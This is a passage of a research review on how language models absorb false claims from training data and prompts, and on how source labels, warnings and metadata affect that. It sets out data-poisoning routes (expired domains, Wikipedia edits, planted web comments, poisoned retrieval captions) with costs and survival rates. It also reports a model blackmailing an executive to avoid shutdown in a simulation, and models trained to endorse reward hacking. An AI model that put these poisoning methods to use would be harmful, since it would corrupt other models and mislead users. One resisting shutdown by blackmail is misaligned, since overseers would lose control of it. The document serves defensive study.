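### Changing the sources and the style

In the credibility test described earlier, it made little difference whether the documents named famous institutions, invented ones or none, but replacing technical language with everyday language lowered belief on some measures.

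The way the researchers measured belief may have caused much of that fall. The fall was clearest when they showed the model two long descriptions, one of the real world and one of the false one, and asked which was more likely to be true. Those descriptions are highly technical, and the model trained on plain language had less training on that kind of text. Its measured belief could therefore have been lower even if the plain documents were just as convincing.

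Other features of the documents mattered more. In a separate test, the researchers started with poor documents that were inconsistent with the description of the false world, supported the claim only vaguely, and had blank placeholders for names. The model's belief in the claim rose substantially when they removed the inconsistencies, and also when they made the documents state the claim more directly. Making the documents look more realistic had a much smaller effect.

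The original Llama model rated most sets of documents as highly synthetic, but training on them still changed its beliefs. Afterward, the trained models rated documents about the claim they had been trained on as more realistic than the original model had.

The credibility test was narrow, however. None of its versions used a source with a bad reputation, like the message board in the Eiffel Tower example. It also used the full set of documents for each claim, so a famous name may not have been able to help much. The researchers varied the number of documents in another test, but did not vary the sources at the same time.

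The result is still evidence against the simplest attack, in which someone puts a famous name on a false text and expects the model to learn it better. On this evidence, the name does little to improve learning when the model trains on a large body of text that is already consistent.

### Warnings that a document is false

The researchers also tried to make the model distrust the documents by putting a notice at the top of each one that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. A longer notice summarised the claim and pointed out which parts were untrue, and a third described the document as a fake from "Makebelievistan". These notices lowered belief in the egregious claims but had little or no effect on belief in the more plausible ones. The model easily identified such documents as untrustworthy when the researchers asked it directly.

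Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Negation Neglect*. They invented six claims, including that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics and that Queen Elizabeth II wrote a graduate-level textbook on Python programming. They generated documents that supported each claim, then added several sentences at the beginning and end of every document saying that the story was entirely false. They finetuned a separate copy of Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, a model with 397 billion parameters, on each set of documents and asked each copy 50 questions about its claim.

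| What the model trained on | Average belief rate |
|---|---|
| No documents | 2.5% |
| Documents without warnings | 92.4% |
| Documents with warnings at the beginning and end | 88.6% |
| Documents with warnings and the true version of events | 39.9% |
| Documents that denied the claim in their own sentences | 0% and 7% (two claims) |

The warnings lowered the belief rate by less than four percentage points. Repeating them before and after every sentence that mentioned the claim also did little to lower it. The model could interpret the warnings, since the belief rate was only 15.3% when the same documents, with warnings, were in its prompt instead of its training data.

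The belief also affected answers that required some reasoning. The news article *LLMs believe false statements even after explicit warnings that they're false* gives the example of a user who runs 100 metres in 12 seconds and asks who would win a race against Sheeran. Models trained on the documents with warnings predicted that Sheeran would win "by a massive margin".

Mayne and colleagues then tried four other kinds of label on a smaller model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. Some documents described the story as fiction, and others gave the claim a 3% probability of being true. According to the same news article, another version attributed the story to an unreliable source, such as a debunked conspiracy website. The average belief rate rose from 12% before training to above 97% afterwards in every condition.

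The conspiracy website test is the closest published one to the example of a message board that places the Eiffel Tower in Rome. It shows that a model can adopt a claim even when the source is disreputable. It can't show whether the label had a small effect, because the rate was above 97% and a respectable source could have raised it by less than three percentage points.

A false document labelled as false could therefore do much the same damage as an unlabelled one. This is a problem for anyone who collects training data, because web pages often repeat a rumour in detail under a heading that calls it false.

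### Why a separate warning fails

A model trained on a paragraph with a warning above it still has to predict the paragraph's words, such as "Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres". It can learn to do so without connecting them to the warning, as with the message-board line in the Eiffel Tower example.

A denial inside the sentence works differently, because the model can predict text such as "Ed Sheeran did not win the 100 metres" well only by learning the denial. This explains why the belief rates in the last row of the table are so low. Even the 7%, for the claim that an invented man named Brennan Holloway was a dentist, seems to come mostly from a simpler association between Holloway and dentistry. After training on documents that said he was not a dentist, the model denied the claim when asked open questions but still tended to write "dentist" when it had to fill in a blank. When the researchers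 left words related to dentistry out of the loss, the rate fell to 1.6%.

Corrections fall in between, probably because they supply a competing answer. A document that names the real winner, Noah Lyles, trains the model to connect Lyles with the race, but the rest still trains it to connect Sheeran with the same race. Corrections worked less well for the more plausible claims.

Mayne and colleagues also tested whether the model was unable to treat the claim as false while predicting the documents, or just tended not to. They trained the smaller Qwen model on documents claiming that Mount Vesuvius erupted in 2015, with repeated warnings that the claim was false. In the first phase, they added 150 questions about the claim with answers that did not support it. The model learned to deny the eruption, and its loss on new documents fell from 2.00 to 1.12, the same drop as without the added questions.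 It could therefore predict the documents just as well without treating the claim as true.

In the second phase, Mayne and colleagues removed the questions and continued training on the documents, and the belief rate quickly rose. They conclude that training is biased towards solutions in which the claim is true, and that it moves away from the alternative unless something prevents it. They acknowledge that this explanation is partial because they do not know where the bias comes from.

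One possible reason is that almost nothing else in the finetuning data mentions the subject. If the model makes Sheeran's victory more likely everywhere, it predicts a web page about gardening just as well as before. In pretraining, it would also have to predict many accurate reports of the race, and would do badly on them if it ignored the warning. In an unpublished run consistent with this explanation, Mayne and colleagues trained a model on equal numbers of documents that supported a claim and documents whose own sentences denied it. One of the researchers recalls that belief in the more egregious claims ended up near zero.

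### Labels that did change what the model believed

Some labels in training data do keep a model from believing false claims. *Believe It or Not* trained a model on conversations in which an assistant repeated a false claim. An instruction before each conversation presented the claim as false but told the assistant to pretend it was true. When questioned later without the instruction, the model did not believe any of the claims. In similar conversations, a plain notice that the claim was false had reduced belief only in the egregious claims.

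They suggest that the model stored what it learned as part of a role, without changing its ordinary beliefs. The format seems to matter, because when the same instruction appeared above a document instead of a conversation, it lowered belief but did not always prevent it.

A simpler explanation, though, is that the instruction included the false description itself, so the model could already predict much of the assistant's answer from the prompt, and training changed its weights less. Mayne and colleagues report a short experiment, not included in their paper, in which they put a paragraph describing the claim in the user's message, excluded it from the loss, and put a whole document in the assistant's reply. The model did not come to believe the claim at all, even though the prompt apparently contained no instruction to pretend. If this explanation is right, the instruction worked because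 it stated the claim, and its warning mattered much less.

A model can also learn to attribute a belief to someone. *To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona* describes training that model on documents which said that a certain claim is false but that Qwen3 believes it. The model then acted as if the claim were true only when its system prompt called it Qwen3. The effect was smaller if the belief would harm the user. The documents taught both that the claim is false and that Qwen3 believes it, so the result agrees with the finding that denials work when they are part of the sentence that states the claim.

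The standard method in *Believe It or Not* puts a marker, the fixed string DOCTAG, at the start of every generated document but not the web pages mixed into the training data, and leaves the marker out of the loss. Without DOCTAG, the models tended to bring up the implanted claim when it was barely relevant. For example, a model trained to believe that an ALS drug had won unanimous approval mentioned that drug when asked how American regulators evaluate treatments for rare neurological diseases. Adding web pages reduced the problem, and DOCTAG reduced it further.

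The model learned from DOCTAG when to raise the subject, but it still gave the false answer to relevant questions without the tag. This is evidence on whether a model would confine a claim to its source, which the pretraining experiments left open. Here, the model did not confine the claim to tagged text, even though the tag perfectly identified the false documents. However, the planted documents were so numerous, and accurate ones on the same subject so rare, that training put little pressure on the model to keep the claim separate.

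Although DOCTAG is a meaningless string, belief fell on two of the tests when the researchers included it in the loss, which trained the model to predict it as well.

### Replications and objections

Penman (2026) reproduced the failure of warnings in a separate paper, *Epistemic Goggles*. He used documents from *Negation Neglect* about Sheeran and Holloway, along with new ones about invented people and things, including novelists. He finetuned Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, and counted how often it gave a coherent answer that treated the claim as false.

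| Subject of the documents | Without warnings | With warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Sheeran | 22% | 22% |
| Holloway | 30% | 0% |
| Invented novelists | 1% | 1% |
| Other invented subjects | 7% | 12% |

The warnings did not reliably help. The 30% figure for Holloway varied a lot between training runs, so it does not show that the warnings made things worse. Two of the four sets of documents came from the original study, so this is not a fully independent replication, but the results from the other two suggest that the problem does not depend on one group's writing.

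Penman also found a way to make models treat the claims as fiction, by training a separate module that adjusts the gradient while a model learns from a document. He trained the module on about 4,000 subjects and rewarded it for bringing the model's answers closer to those of a copy informed that the documents were fictional. With the module, and no warnings in the documents, models treated the Sheeran claim as false in 94% of answers and the Holloway claim in 76%. The weights can therefore hold both a claim and the information that it is fictional, but ordinary training on the annotated documents doesn't reliably put that information there.

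Another version of the module taught the model that the documents came from a test by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The model mentioned this origin in 79% of the answers in which it rejected the claim about Holloway, and in 10% of those about Sheeran, where fewer questions raised the claim. It never mentioned the origin when answering neutral questions. The model had learned the documents' source from training and could use it selectively, but only after someone had altered the gradient for that purpose.

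An informal experiment posted online after *Negation Neglect* seemed to show that better warnings would solve the problem. The experimenter reported that flatly stating that the document was false had little effect, but models believed the claim significantly less if the text attributed it to a known fiction author or quoted a credible expert who denied it. The explanation given was that models had seen such framings before and had learned how to treat them.

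This would matter because it would mean that a source's existing reputation can affect learning. But the experiment used a single claim, and a reader pointed out that the model might have learned to reject only that claim. The experimenter agreed that differences in wording explained much of the result. Any mention of athletics or medals seemed to help, and it was hard to get general denials to work. When a credible expert says that Sheeran won no medal, the model gets a specific denial to learn, so the effect may have little to do with the expert's credibility. To separate the two, the experimenter would need to attribute the same denial to an expert and to a stranger, and repeat this for many claims.

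A more basic objection is that models can clearly tell fiction from fact, since none of them treats Harry Potter as real. Mayne and colleagues reply that many other documents describe Harry Potter as a series of books and films, so it is hard to know what a model learned from the novels alone. They also ran a few rough tests with retracted scientific papers, which often remain online with a short notice. In some cases, a model gave the retracted finding when asked about the topic but mentioned the retraction when asked about the paper itself. This looks like the same failure in ordinary training data, but the evidence is weak because the model may have trained on copies of the paper from before the retraction.

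Nobody has yet shown how large the effect is in pretraining. Mayne and colleagues used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a much smaller set of added ones. Their results were stable when they varied the number of added weights, but they did not settle whether they would get the same results by training all the weights or by spreading the documents through a large and varied dataset.

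### What the belief tests leave out

There is also some doubt about what these experiments measure. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief* replicates some earlier results on synthetic documents and argues that the metrics are the main weakness, because models have "belief-like behavioral tendencies" rather than crisp, checkable beliefs.

In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) found that a model passed the usual tests but its new belief did not work as they had hoped. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable. Reward hacking means exploiting a flaw in a test instead of doing the task, and models that learn to do it can start to misbehave more widely. After training, the model spoke favourably of reward hacking and defended it in debates.

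They then trained it to cheat on coding problems. If the model had fully absorbed the idea that cheating was acceptable, this training should not have led to wider misbehaviour. A short prompt with the same message prevented that misbehaviour, but the documents did not. Models trained on the documents had misalignment scores of 0.37 to 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that learned to cheat without the documents or the prompt. However, when Jose and Stastny used documents to link reward hacking with particular ethical views that the model had not connected with it before, the later training brought out those views.

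They conclude that synthetic documents create new associations more predictably than they override old ones. An attacker who only wants a model to repeat a false claim may not care how deeply the model believes it. But the difference between new and old associations matters for source markers, because a random tag has no earlier associations for training to override, whereas a famous newspaper or a conspiracy website has many.

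### How these results fit with the tag experiments

It is odd that a random string matters in the alias experiment when a famous university or a page of warnings does not. This is most likely because the model had learned from other data in the same training run which tag to rely on, in line with Imran and colleagues' interpretation.

The model could not learn from the realistic documents that a famous institution is usually right or that a warning should change its answers, because every document in a set promoted the same claim and the web pages alongside them were about something else. It had to apply whatever it had learned about institutions and warnings in pretraining.

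Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest that models learn to distinguish reliable from unreliable text. Mayne and colleagues conclude that any such mechanism either does not generalise broadly or is weaker than one might expect. They suspect that models have rarely seen long documents with a notice that everything in them is false, and so have never learned to use such a notice in training.

The experiments also differ in several other ways, and researchers have tested only some of them.

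| Difference | Tag experiments | Realistic documents | Evidence on whether it matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the marker got its meaning | From many examples in the same run | Mostly from earlier training | One small test, with mixed or negative results |
| Amount of text per claim | One short definition | Thousands of documents | More text raises belief, but no test varied text and source together |
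| Markers in one run | Good and bad tags side by side | Usually one version per model | No direct test |
| What the model already knew | Nothing about the aliases | Often enough to reject the claim | Brief notices helped only with egregious claims |
| Position of the marker | Next to the claim | Usually around or within a long document | Repeating warnings beside each mention did not solve the problem |
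| Size of model | Mostly under 10 billion parameters | 8 billion to 397 billion | Warnings failed at both ends of the range |

Model size and the position of warnings look like poor explanations for why warnings fail. Warnings were about as ineffective for a model with 397 billion parameters as for one with 8 billion, and putting them right next to the claim was not enough to make them work. Nobody has tested these differences separately for famous institutions.

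The amount of text is a more serious alternative to the explanation based on learning. In the toy version of the alias experiment, definitions stopped making a difference once the model had enough questions to learn from. Thousands of documents on one claim could similarly lead the model to treat it as true whatever the source. The gap between tags on questions about people's attributes was also small, and a gap of that size would be hard to detect among claims as different as a golfer's career and the law of gravity.

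Each model usually trained on only one version of the documents, which may also matter. If every document about a claim cites a famous university, the citation does not help the model tell good documents from bad ones, whereas the two tags in the alias experiment did.

Two experiments suggest that models can learn a general rule about how to treat claims if they train on enough of them. Penman's module worked on new subjects after training on thousands of others. In Sutradhar and Roger's experiment with a labelled slot, a model trained on documents about only 100 facts accepted new ones 65% of the time, and training on more facts raised the rate. They included some true facts so that the model would not learn to treat the label as a sign that the text after it was false.

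Neither experiment shows that ordinary training on marked documents would have the same effect. Penman used a special objective, and Sutradhar and Roger kept the label and the fact in the prompt when they asked their questions. Mayne and colleagues came closest to testing this when they tried to teach a model what their warnings meant. They trained it on documents with warnings about several claims, and on other documents that consistently described those claims as false, so that it could learn to connect a warning with a false claim. Their small experiment gave mixed or negative results, which counts against the explanation based on learning. But it may have included too few claims, since even the labelled slot worked better with thousands of facts than with a hundred.

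## How much models trust source labels in the prompt

An attacker who copies a source's marker needs the model to already trust that source more than others. When researchers put conflicting claims with source labels in a prompt, most models favor some sources over others, in roughly the order a newspaper reader might expect. This doesn't show that models learn more from the favored sources in training, where naming famous institutions made almost no difference. But an attacker could exploit the ranking without influencing training, because many applications now put retrieved web pages in the model's prompt.

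### A ranking of invented sources

If a model sides with a famous newspaper against an unknown blog, the reason could be the newspaper's politics, its fame, or what the model already knows about the subject. *Whose Facts Win?* avoided this problem by inventing both the sources and the facts. The researchers took fictional people, buildings and companies, and made pairs of tables that disagreed about one detail, such as a person's date of birth. They asked each model which version was right, first without sources and then with a source for each table:

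source preference = p(answer A, with sources) − p(answer A, without sources)

Suppose a model gives answer A a probability of 50% without sources. If the probability rises to 70% when A is attributed to a government agency and B to a social media user, the preference for the agency is 20 percentage points. The researchers averaged this preference over 7,440 pairs and showed each pair in both orders, because models often favour an answer based on its position.

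The 13 openly available models had between 3 and 72 billion parameters. Overall, they ranked government agencies first, then newspapers, then individual people and social media users. Eleven of the 13 preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual, and the count was still 11 when the models could also say that the question had no answer. The models also preferred newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers. A person's age, gender or academic title had only a weak effect.

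Repetition overturned this ranking. When the researchers showed a social media user's table twice and the government agency's table once, every model favoured the user's version, with an average shift of 30 points. The shift was 34 points when the two copies were attributed to different users, but only 6 when a single copy named both users. The models therefore responded mainly to the second copy of the text and very little to the second source. Telling the models to consider credibility and ignore repetition helped, but usually did not restore the original ranking.

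An attacker may do better by repeating a claim than by borrowing a respected name. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) cites a large test by Ashkinaze and colleagues in which models were close to chance at telling reliable sources from unreliable ones, and relied about twice as much on a source's popularity as on its reliability. Popularity is also easier to fake than a record of reliability.

The invented facts also made the models unusually dependent on the labels, because both versions were equally plausible and the models had no prior knowledge of either. A model that had already learned that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris could use that knowledge to reject a claim that it is in Rome, even if the claim were labeled as coming from a government agency.

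*Label Over Logic?* (2026) found no systematic effect of source labels when three models judged whether comments contained a logical fallacy, although the labels did influence people. This could be because a model can find a fallacy by reading the comment, but can't tell from a table which of two birth dates is right.

### Real names and addresses

*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested models' preferences among real news outlets, journals and online shops. In the news test, twelve models compared pairs of stories with the same content but attributed to different outlets, and chose which met higher journalistic standards. Many of the models had strong preferences, and those models largely agreed with one another.

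The models' preferences for outlets mostly carried over from an outlet's name to its web address and social media accounts, as long as these looked like the name. GPT-4.1-Nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check in 80% of comparisons when the prompt gave its name, but in only 53% when it gave the handle @apfactcheck. Khan and colleagues warn that attackers could exploit such associations by impersonating a brand.

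A borrowed journal name is also more persuasive when it suits the paper's subject. Models chose the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time when its name was attached to medical papers, but only 19% when it was attached to computer vision papers.

In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) looked for the same preferences in real web searches. Twelve models searched for products, hotels and academic papers, and the researchers identified which websites each model favoured among items that met the same requirements. They then compared pairs in which one item met one requirement fewer, counting only cases where the model selected just one of the two. Models chose the worse item 68% of the time when it came from a favoured site and the better item came from a disfavoured one, 19% of the time when both sites were neutral, and 2% of the time when the favoured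 site had the better item. These figures are medians across models and types of search.

Some of this gap is expected, because Song and colleagues used the same searches to decide which sites were favoured. Favoured sites might also write better descriptions. A second test gives stronger evidence, because it changed only the source label and kept each item's title and content. Every model selected the items more often under a favoured label. Changing the label is close to what an attacker who borrows a marker would do, except that here the label affects what the model selects from its prompt, not what it learns.

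### Where a model represents credibility

Do models have an internal representation of how credible a source is? Liao and Cao (2026), in *Brand-as-Memory*, looked for one in vision-language models, which take images as well as text. They made screenshots of ordinary news articles, changed the outlet's name at the top, and asked: "Is this a credible, trustworthy news source?" They scored the answer as

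credibility score = log(p(Yes) ÷ p(No))

In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the average score ranged from +6.3 for *The New York Times* (odds of more than 500 to 1 in favour of "Yes") to −4.6 for the *National Enquirer* (about 100 to 1 against). The model ranked the eight outlets much as a professional ratings site does, though it overrated the *Daily Mail*.

To find where this judgment arises, Liao and Cao ran the model on two screenshots that differed only in the outlet. They copied the last token's activations from one run into the other, one layer at a time, and measured how far the second run's score moved towards the first's. Copying from early layers changed the score very little. The score began to shift at layer 19 of 28, and copying from late layers moved it nearly all the way. A model from another family showed a similar pattern at the same relative depth. Liao and Cao conclude that the judgment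 forms in layers 19 to 21. However, they tested only the last token, so the model may have recognised the outlet in earlier layers, at the tokens that cover the top of the image.

They then tested whether they could change the judgment by intervening on the activations. They used a sparse autoencoder, which splits activations into simpler components, to find a component associated with low credibility. Adding it when the screenshot showed a highly rated outlet reduced the gap in scores between highly and poorly rated outlets by 41% on badly sourced articles. The gap was almost certain to shrink because the intervention lowered only the highly rated outlets' scores. The stronger evidence is that the model kept 75% of its sensitivity to the article's content, and that the component also shifted the scores of seven outlets that weren't used to find it.

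A one-sentence instruction to judge by the evidence and ignore the outlet reduced the gap by 89%. But Khan and colleagues found such instructions largely ineffective, so an instruction that works for one model and task may fail for another.

Liao and Cao also compared the outlet's influence with that of the evidence in the article. Each article had a well-sourced version and a version with anonymous sources and sensational wording. The outlet had about 1.8 times as much influence on the score as the quality of the sourcing. A badly sourced article from a respected outlet still scored +1.58, while a well-sourced one from a disreputable outlet scored −1.00.

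This ratio is less alarming than it sounds, because the question was whether the *source* was credible, and it is reasonable to judge a newspaper more by its reputation than by one article. When Liao and Cao asked instead whether the article cited specific sources, the model based its answer on the text and gave the outlet almost no weight. The ratio would also be smaller if the two outlets had more similar reputations than *The New York Times* and the *National Enquirer* do. Across seven models, it ranged from 0.44 to 3.44 and was above 1 for five.

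The kind of marker made a large difference. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a web address without a logo or outlet name still outweighed the sourcing, by about 1.5 to 1. A named author or an authority quoted in the text had almost no effect. An attacker who can only write "According to an encyclopedia" in a comment might therefore gain much less than one whose text appears under the encyclopedia's own address. But asking about the source favours the address here too, and asking whether the claim was true might give a different result.

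### Recognising the better source without relying on it

In *The SMeL Test*, all the models could identify which sources were more reliable than others, but they often repeated claims from unreliable ones anyway. The test gave them a factual question and a single relevant document from an untrustworthy source, such as a fan fiction site, and told them to ignore such sources and say when they didn't know the answer. Every model still repeated the document's answer more than 35% of the time, and most did so nearly always. They did much better when a reliable document contradicted the unreliable one, and models that reasoned before answering did best.

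In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) gave 13 models scenarios in which two sources disagreed about a fact. One source had been right in seven of its last eight reports and the other in four. In separate prompts, the researchers asked which source had the better record and which claim the model supported. They then swapped the two records and asked again. A model that relied entirely on the records would support the other claim after every swap.

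| Model | How often it identified the better source | Change in its choices when the records were swapped |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100 points |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88 points |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 99% | 33 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6 points |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0 points |

All six models almost always identified the source with the better record, but the effect on their choices ranged from total to none. An attacker who asked a model which sources it trusts could therefore learn very little about which labels would affect its choices.

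Some of the models that ignored the records could be made to use them. In Qwen3.5-27B, restating the relevant facts before the decision raised the effect of the swap from 1 point to about 26. Laying out the facts source by source and adding a rule for weighing them raised it to 64 points. Both methods had very little effect on a smaller model from the same family.

The study's results on repetition also differ from those in *Whose Facts Win?*. Repeating a report changed Qwen3.5-27B's choices by only 2 points, while a second report changed them by 59 points more when it was based on separate evidence than when it was based on the same evidence. The scenarios stated where each report came from, which may have helped, and the model was newer than the ones tested in *Whose Facts Win?*.

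These results are compatible with the rankings of real outlets, because a track record stated in the prompt is a different kind of marker from a famous name. A model could trust a well-known newspaper by name and still ignore a list of the paper's past errors.

### Teaching a model to trust a label

Training can also give a model a new preference for a source. Song and colleagues trained models with direct preference optimisation, which uses pairs of responses to make the better one more likely. When one source was more often attached to the better item, the models learned to prefer that source. A developer who only wants to reward good choices could therefore accidentally teach a model to favour a particular website. Training on balanced pairs reduced an existing preference.

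Sutradhar and Roger went further with the labelled slot described earlier, which they call a facts tag. They wanted the model to treat the tag's contents as things it already knew. They computed the loss only on the document after the tag and mixed in ordinary conversations in which the tag was missing, empty or irrelevant.

Qwen3-8B's success rate of 86%, mentioned earlier, was for facts much like those in its training. The method worked less well on false claims from two public datasets, where its success rate rose from about 16% with 100 training facts to about 60% with 4,000.

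One test of whether the model believed the facts or had just learned to go along with the tag was to tell it twice that reliable sources contradicted the false fact. The trained model still asserted the false fact in 47% of conversations, compared with 0.6% for the original model.

Sutradhar and Roger also looked for signs of doubt in the activations. They estimated which words a middle layer was making the model more likely to produce, and counted how many of the top ten were words such as "false" or "wrong". When false statements were in an ordinary system prompt, the original model averaged 1.74 such words and the trained models just over 0.3. When the false statements were inside the tag, the original model averaged 1.46 and the trained models almost none.

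Training therefore made the models less sceptical of the system prompt in general, and the tag removed nearly all the remaining signs of doubt. This is the study's best evidence that the models had learned to treat the tag itself as authoritative. It doesn't prove that they believed the tag's contents, since a model that had learned to use the contents without checking them might show just as little doubt.

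The method worked less well for events after the model's original training data ended, because the model tended to attribute these to the prompt. A larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, acted on about 90% of the new facts but usually cited the prompt or the tag as its source. It acted on them without citing either at most 20% of the time. Further training that penalised any mention of the tag made Qwen3-8B cite it less, but Sutradhar and Roger acknowledge that this might only teach a model not to mention where a fact came from.

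The tag also influenced behaviour no more than ordinary instructions did. In a simulated office where the model could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down, it did so in 11 of 60 runs. Giving it the goal of putting results before ethics raised this to 23 runs when the goal was in the system prompt, but only to 14 when it was in the tag.

Training can clearly make a tag affect how a model treats the text inside it. To exploit this, an attacker would have to influence the model's training and later get a false claim into the same tag in a user's prompt, which is much like using a backdoor trigger. The experiment doesn't show that the model would learn more from new training documents that carried the tag. Measuring the internalisation gap in the trained model would test whether it does.

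In a short trial, Sutradhar and Roger compared three learning rates, which set the size of each training step. At the lowest rate, the model accepted a false fact only when the tag was present. At rates two and four times higher, it began to accept the fact without the tag as well. Whether a model accepts a labelled claim only when the label is present may therefore depend on the learning rate, which developers choose for other reasons.

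### Poisoned metadata in retrieval systems

Attackers can also use metadata against a system without changing the model's weights. A retrieval system searches a database for entries relevant to a user's question and puts them in the prompt. In *Hidden in the Metadata*, Edemacu and Shokri (2026) attacked systems that retrieve captioned images. They did not change the images but, for each question, added one caption that contained a false answer and was likely to rank highly in the search. The attack succeeded in up to 91% of cases on one set of questions and 66% on another.

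These captions contained the false claims themselves, so the attack did not depend on the model trusting a source. The attack also works only while the caption is in the database, whereas a false claim learned in training stays in the model's weights after the original page is gone.

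## How marked text reaches training data, and how much is needed

A false claim has to get into the training data before it can change a model's weights. Someone has to publish it on a page that a crawler visits, extraction software has to keep it, and it has to pass filters that discard most of the web. During these steps, the text can lose its source markers or gain new ones.

### Expired domains and edited encyclopedias

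Most early research on poisoning assumed that an attacker could somehow change the training data. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) found two practical ways to do this.

The first route uses expired web domains. Many large image datasets are lists of web addresses, and users download the images from those addresses. When a domain on the list expires, anyone can buy it and put different images at the old addresses. Carlini and colleagues calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of the images in either of two popular datasets. With $1,000, an attacker could have controlled between 0.02% and 0.79% of the images in each of the ten datasets they studied.

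The buyer also gets the address and any reputation it earned under the previous owner. Carlini and colleagues note that attackers already buy expired domains to exploit this "residual trust", for example to spread malware. Text datasets are less exposed, because Common Crawl stores copies of pages that a new owner can't change. However, the next crawl would record the attacker's text under the old address. If a developer trained a model on both the old and new copies with their addresses attached, the attacker would have bought a marker with a good record instead of spending years building one. This is an inference, since the researchers did not study source markers.

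The second route is to edit Wikipedia shortly before someone takes a snapshot. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) cites a conservative estimate from the earlier work that an attacker could change 6.5% of English Wikipedia this way. Wikipedia made up 4.3% of the open pretraining dataset the paper considered, so the paper estimates that an attacker could change 0.27% of the whole dataset.

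Wikipedia may matter less in newer datasets. Graf and colleagues report that it makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, the collection used to train the open models in *Olmo 3* (2025). This figure is not directly comparable with the earlier percentage, because it counts documents and Wikipedia articles may be longer than average. Still, almost all of Dolma 3's documents come from ordinary web pages, so Graf and colleagues looked for a way to get marked text into training data through those pages.

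### Following a comment to the training set

They chose comment sections. Their analysis, called HALFLIFE, estimates the chance that a planted comment ends up in a training set:

P(included) = P(page accepts comments) × P(extraction keeps the comment) × P(page passes the filters)

Each probability assumes that the comment survived the previous step. The researchers took pages from a late-2025 Common Crawl snapshot, replaced existing comments with questions and answers averaging 37.5 words, and processed the pages with the same kind of software that produced Dolma 3. They did not post anything on real sites, to avoid harming them.

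| Step | Share that survived |
|---|---|
| The page has a comment section | 3.4% |
| The comment remains after text extraction | 71.9% |
| The page passes rules on length, repetition and blocked addresses | 28.8% |
| The page passes the English-language filter | 40.4% |
| The page passes the quality filter | 47.1% |
| All steps | 0.13% |

Most of the loss occurs at the first step, because few pages have comments. About 4% of the comments an attacker managed to place would reach the training set.

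The content of the comment made little difference to whether a page passed the filters. Pages with their original comments passed 7.2% of the time, compared with 5.5% for pages with planted ones, a difference that Graf and colleagues do not consider significant. They also had GPT-4.1 rewrite comments over several rounds, using feedback on which ones had passed, but this did not significantly improve the pass rate. This is probably because the filters score whole pages, and a few dozen words barely change a long page's score. One comment claiming that gravity does not exist in Australia was on a page that scored almost 300 times the quality threshold for its topic.

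To poison 0.13% of documents, an attacker would have to comment on every page in the crawl that has a comment section. Graf and colleagues point out that this is about twice Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3, but the comparison makes the attack sound larger than it is, since each poisoned document would be someone else's page with one false comment added. In a separate count of pages with comment sections, only about 23% let people post without an account. The researchers acknowledge that some sites may have protections against automated posting that don't appear in the crawled pages, and that another developer's filters could give a different result.

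The estimate is more worrying if an attacker needs only a small number of documents. To get 250 into the training set, the attacker would have to try about 190,000 randomly chosen pages, most of which would have no comment section. Graf and colleagues consider this feasible with automated software.

Buying advertising space on a page doesn't work nearly as well. The researchers examined more than a million advertising slots in crawled pages and found no text advertisements, because a browser normally loads advertisements after it receives the page. They then loaded pages in a real browser, but most advertisements appeared in separate frames that text extraction could not read. An advertiser on a newspaper's site is therefore very unlikely to get text into the training data under the newspaper's address.

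### What happens to the markers

A source claim in a comment, such as "according to the encyclopedia", survives extraction if the rest of the comment does. Markers elsewhere on the page are less likely to survive, because extraction software removes menus and repeated page elements and may also remove a publisher's name from the top of an article. The crawler records the page's address separately, so extraction doesn't affect it.

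Extraction can also preserve a marker the commenter invented. Graf and colleagues posted a comment on a private test site running WordPress, the most common comment platform in their data, and the extracted text included the username. A username that resembles an institution's name would presumably survive too.

Deduplication, which removes repeated documents, did not affect how many planted comments survived, which is unsurprising if the comments were on different pages. It could matter more for a copied article, because it might keep the copy at a little-known address and delete the original publisher's version. A developer who puts web addresses above the training text would then give the article the wrong source.

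Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose, which can remove a marker without removing the claim. Graf and colleagues tested this by asking GPT-4o-mini to paraphrase each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia. False claims that favoured one company over another survived in 65.3% of documents. In another test, harmful answers survived in 70.0% of documents, but the accompanying trigger string survived in 6.7%.

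Rewriting would probably remove a meaningless tag, like those in the alias experiment, about as often as it removes the trigger. The researchers did not test source claims in ordinary language, which a rewriting model might keep as information or drop as unnecessary. Rewriting can even add a marker that helps an attacker, since a clumsy comment may come out sounding like an encyclopedia entry.

### Posting under someone else's address

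The article and comments extracted from a newspaper's page form a single document. Under metadata conditioning, the developer's program would therefore put the newspaper's address above the comments as well as the article, unless it separated them first.

No one has tested whether this makes a model learn the comment better. The argument combines Graf and colleagues' finding that comments survive extraction with the earlier evidence that models can use addresses in pretraining.

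The comment would probably benefit less than the newspaper's own articles, for several reasons. The model could learn that text near the end of these pages, with usernames and informal language, agrees with other sources less often than the articles do. The comment may also be thousands of words below the address, whereas the tags in the alias experiment were right next to the claims. The model might also learn the comment mainly as something that appears on that newspaper's pages, as in the earlier example of a claim tied to a dishonest website.

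The host site's address is more certain to help an attacker before training, when the data is filtered. A filter that blocks particular websites would accept a comment on an approved site even if it would reject the commenter's own site.

### How quality scores can multiply a text

Developers use quality scores to filter documents and also to decide how often a model trains on each one. Looking reliable can therefore help a text pass the filter and increase how often the model trains on it.

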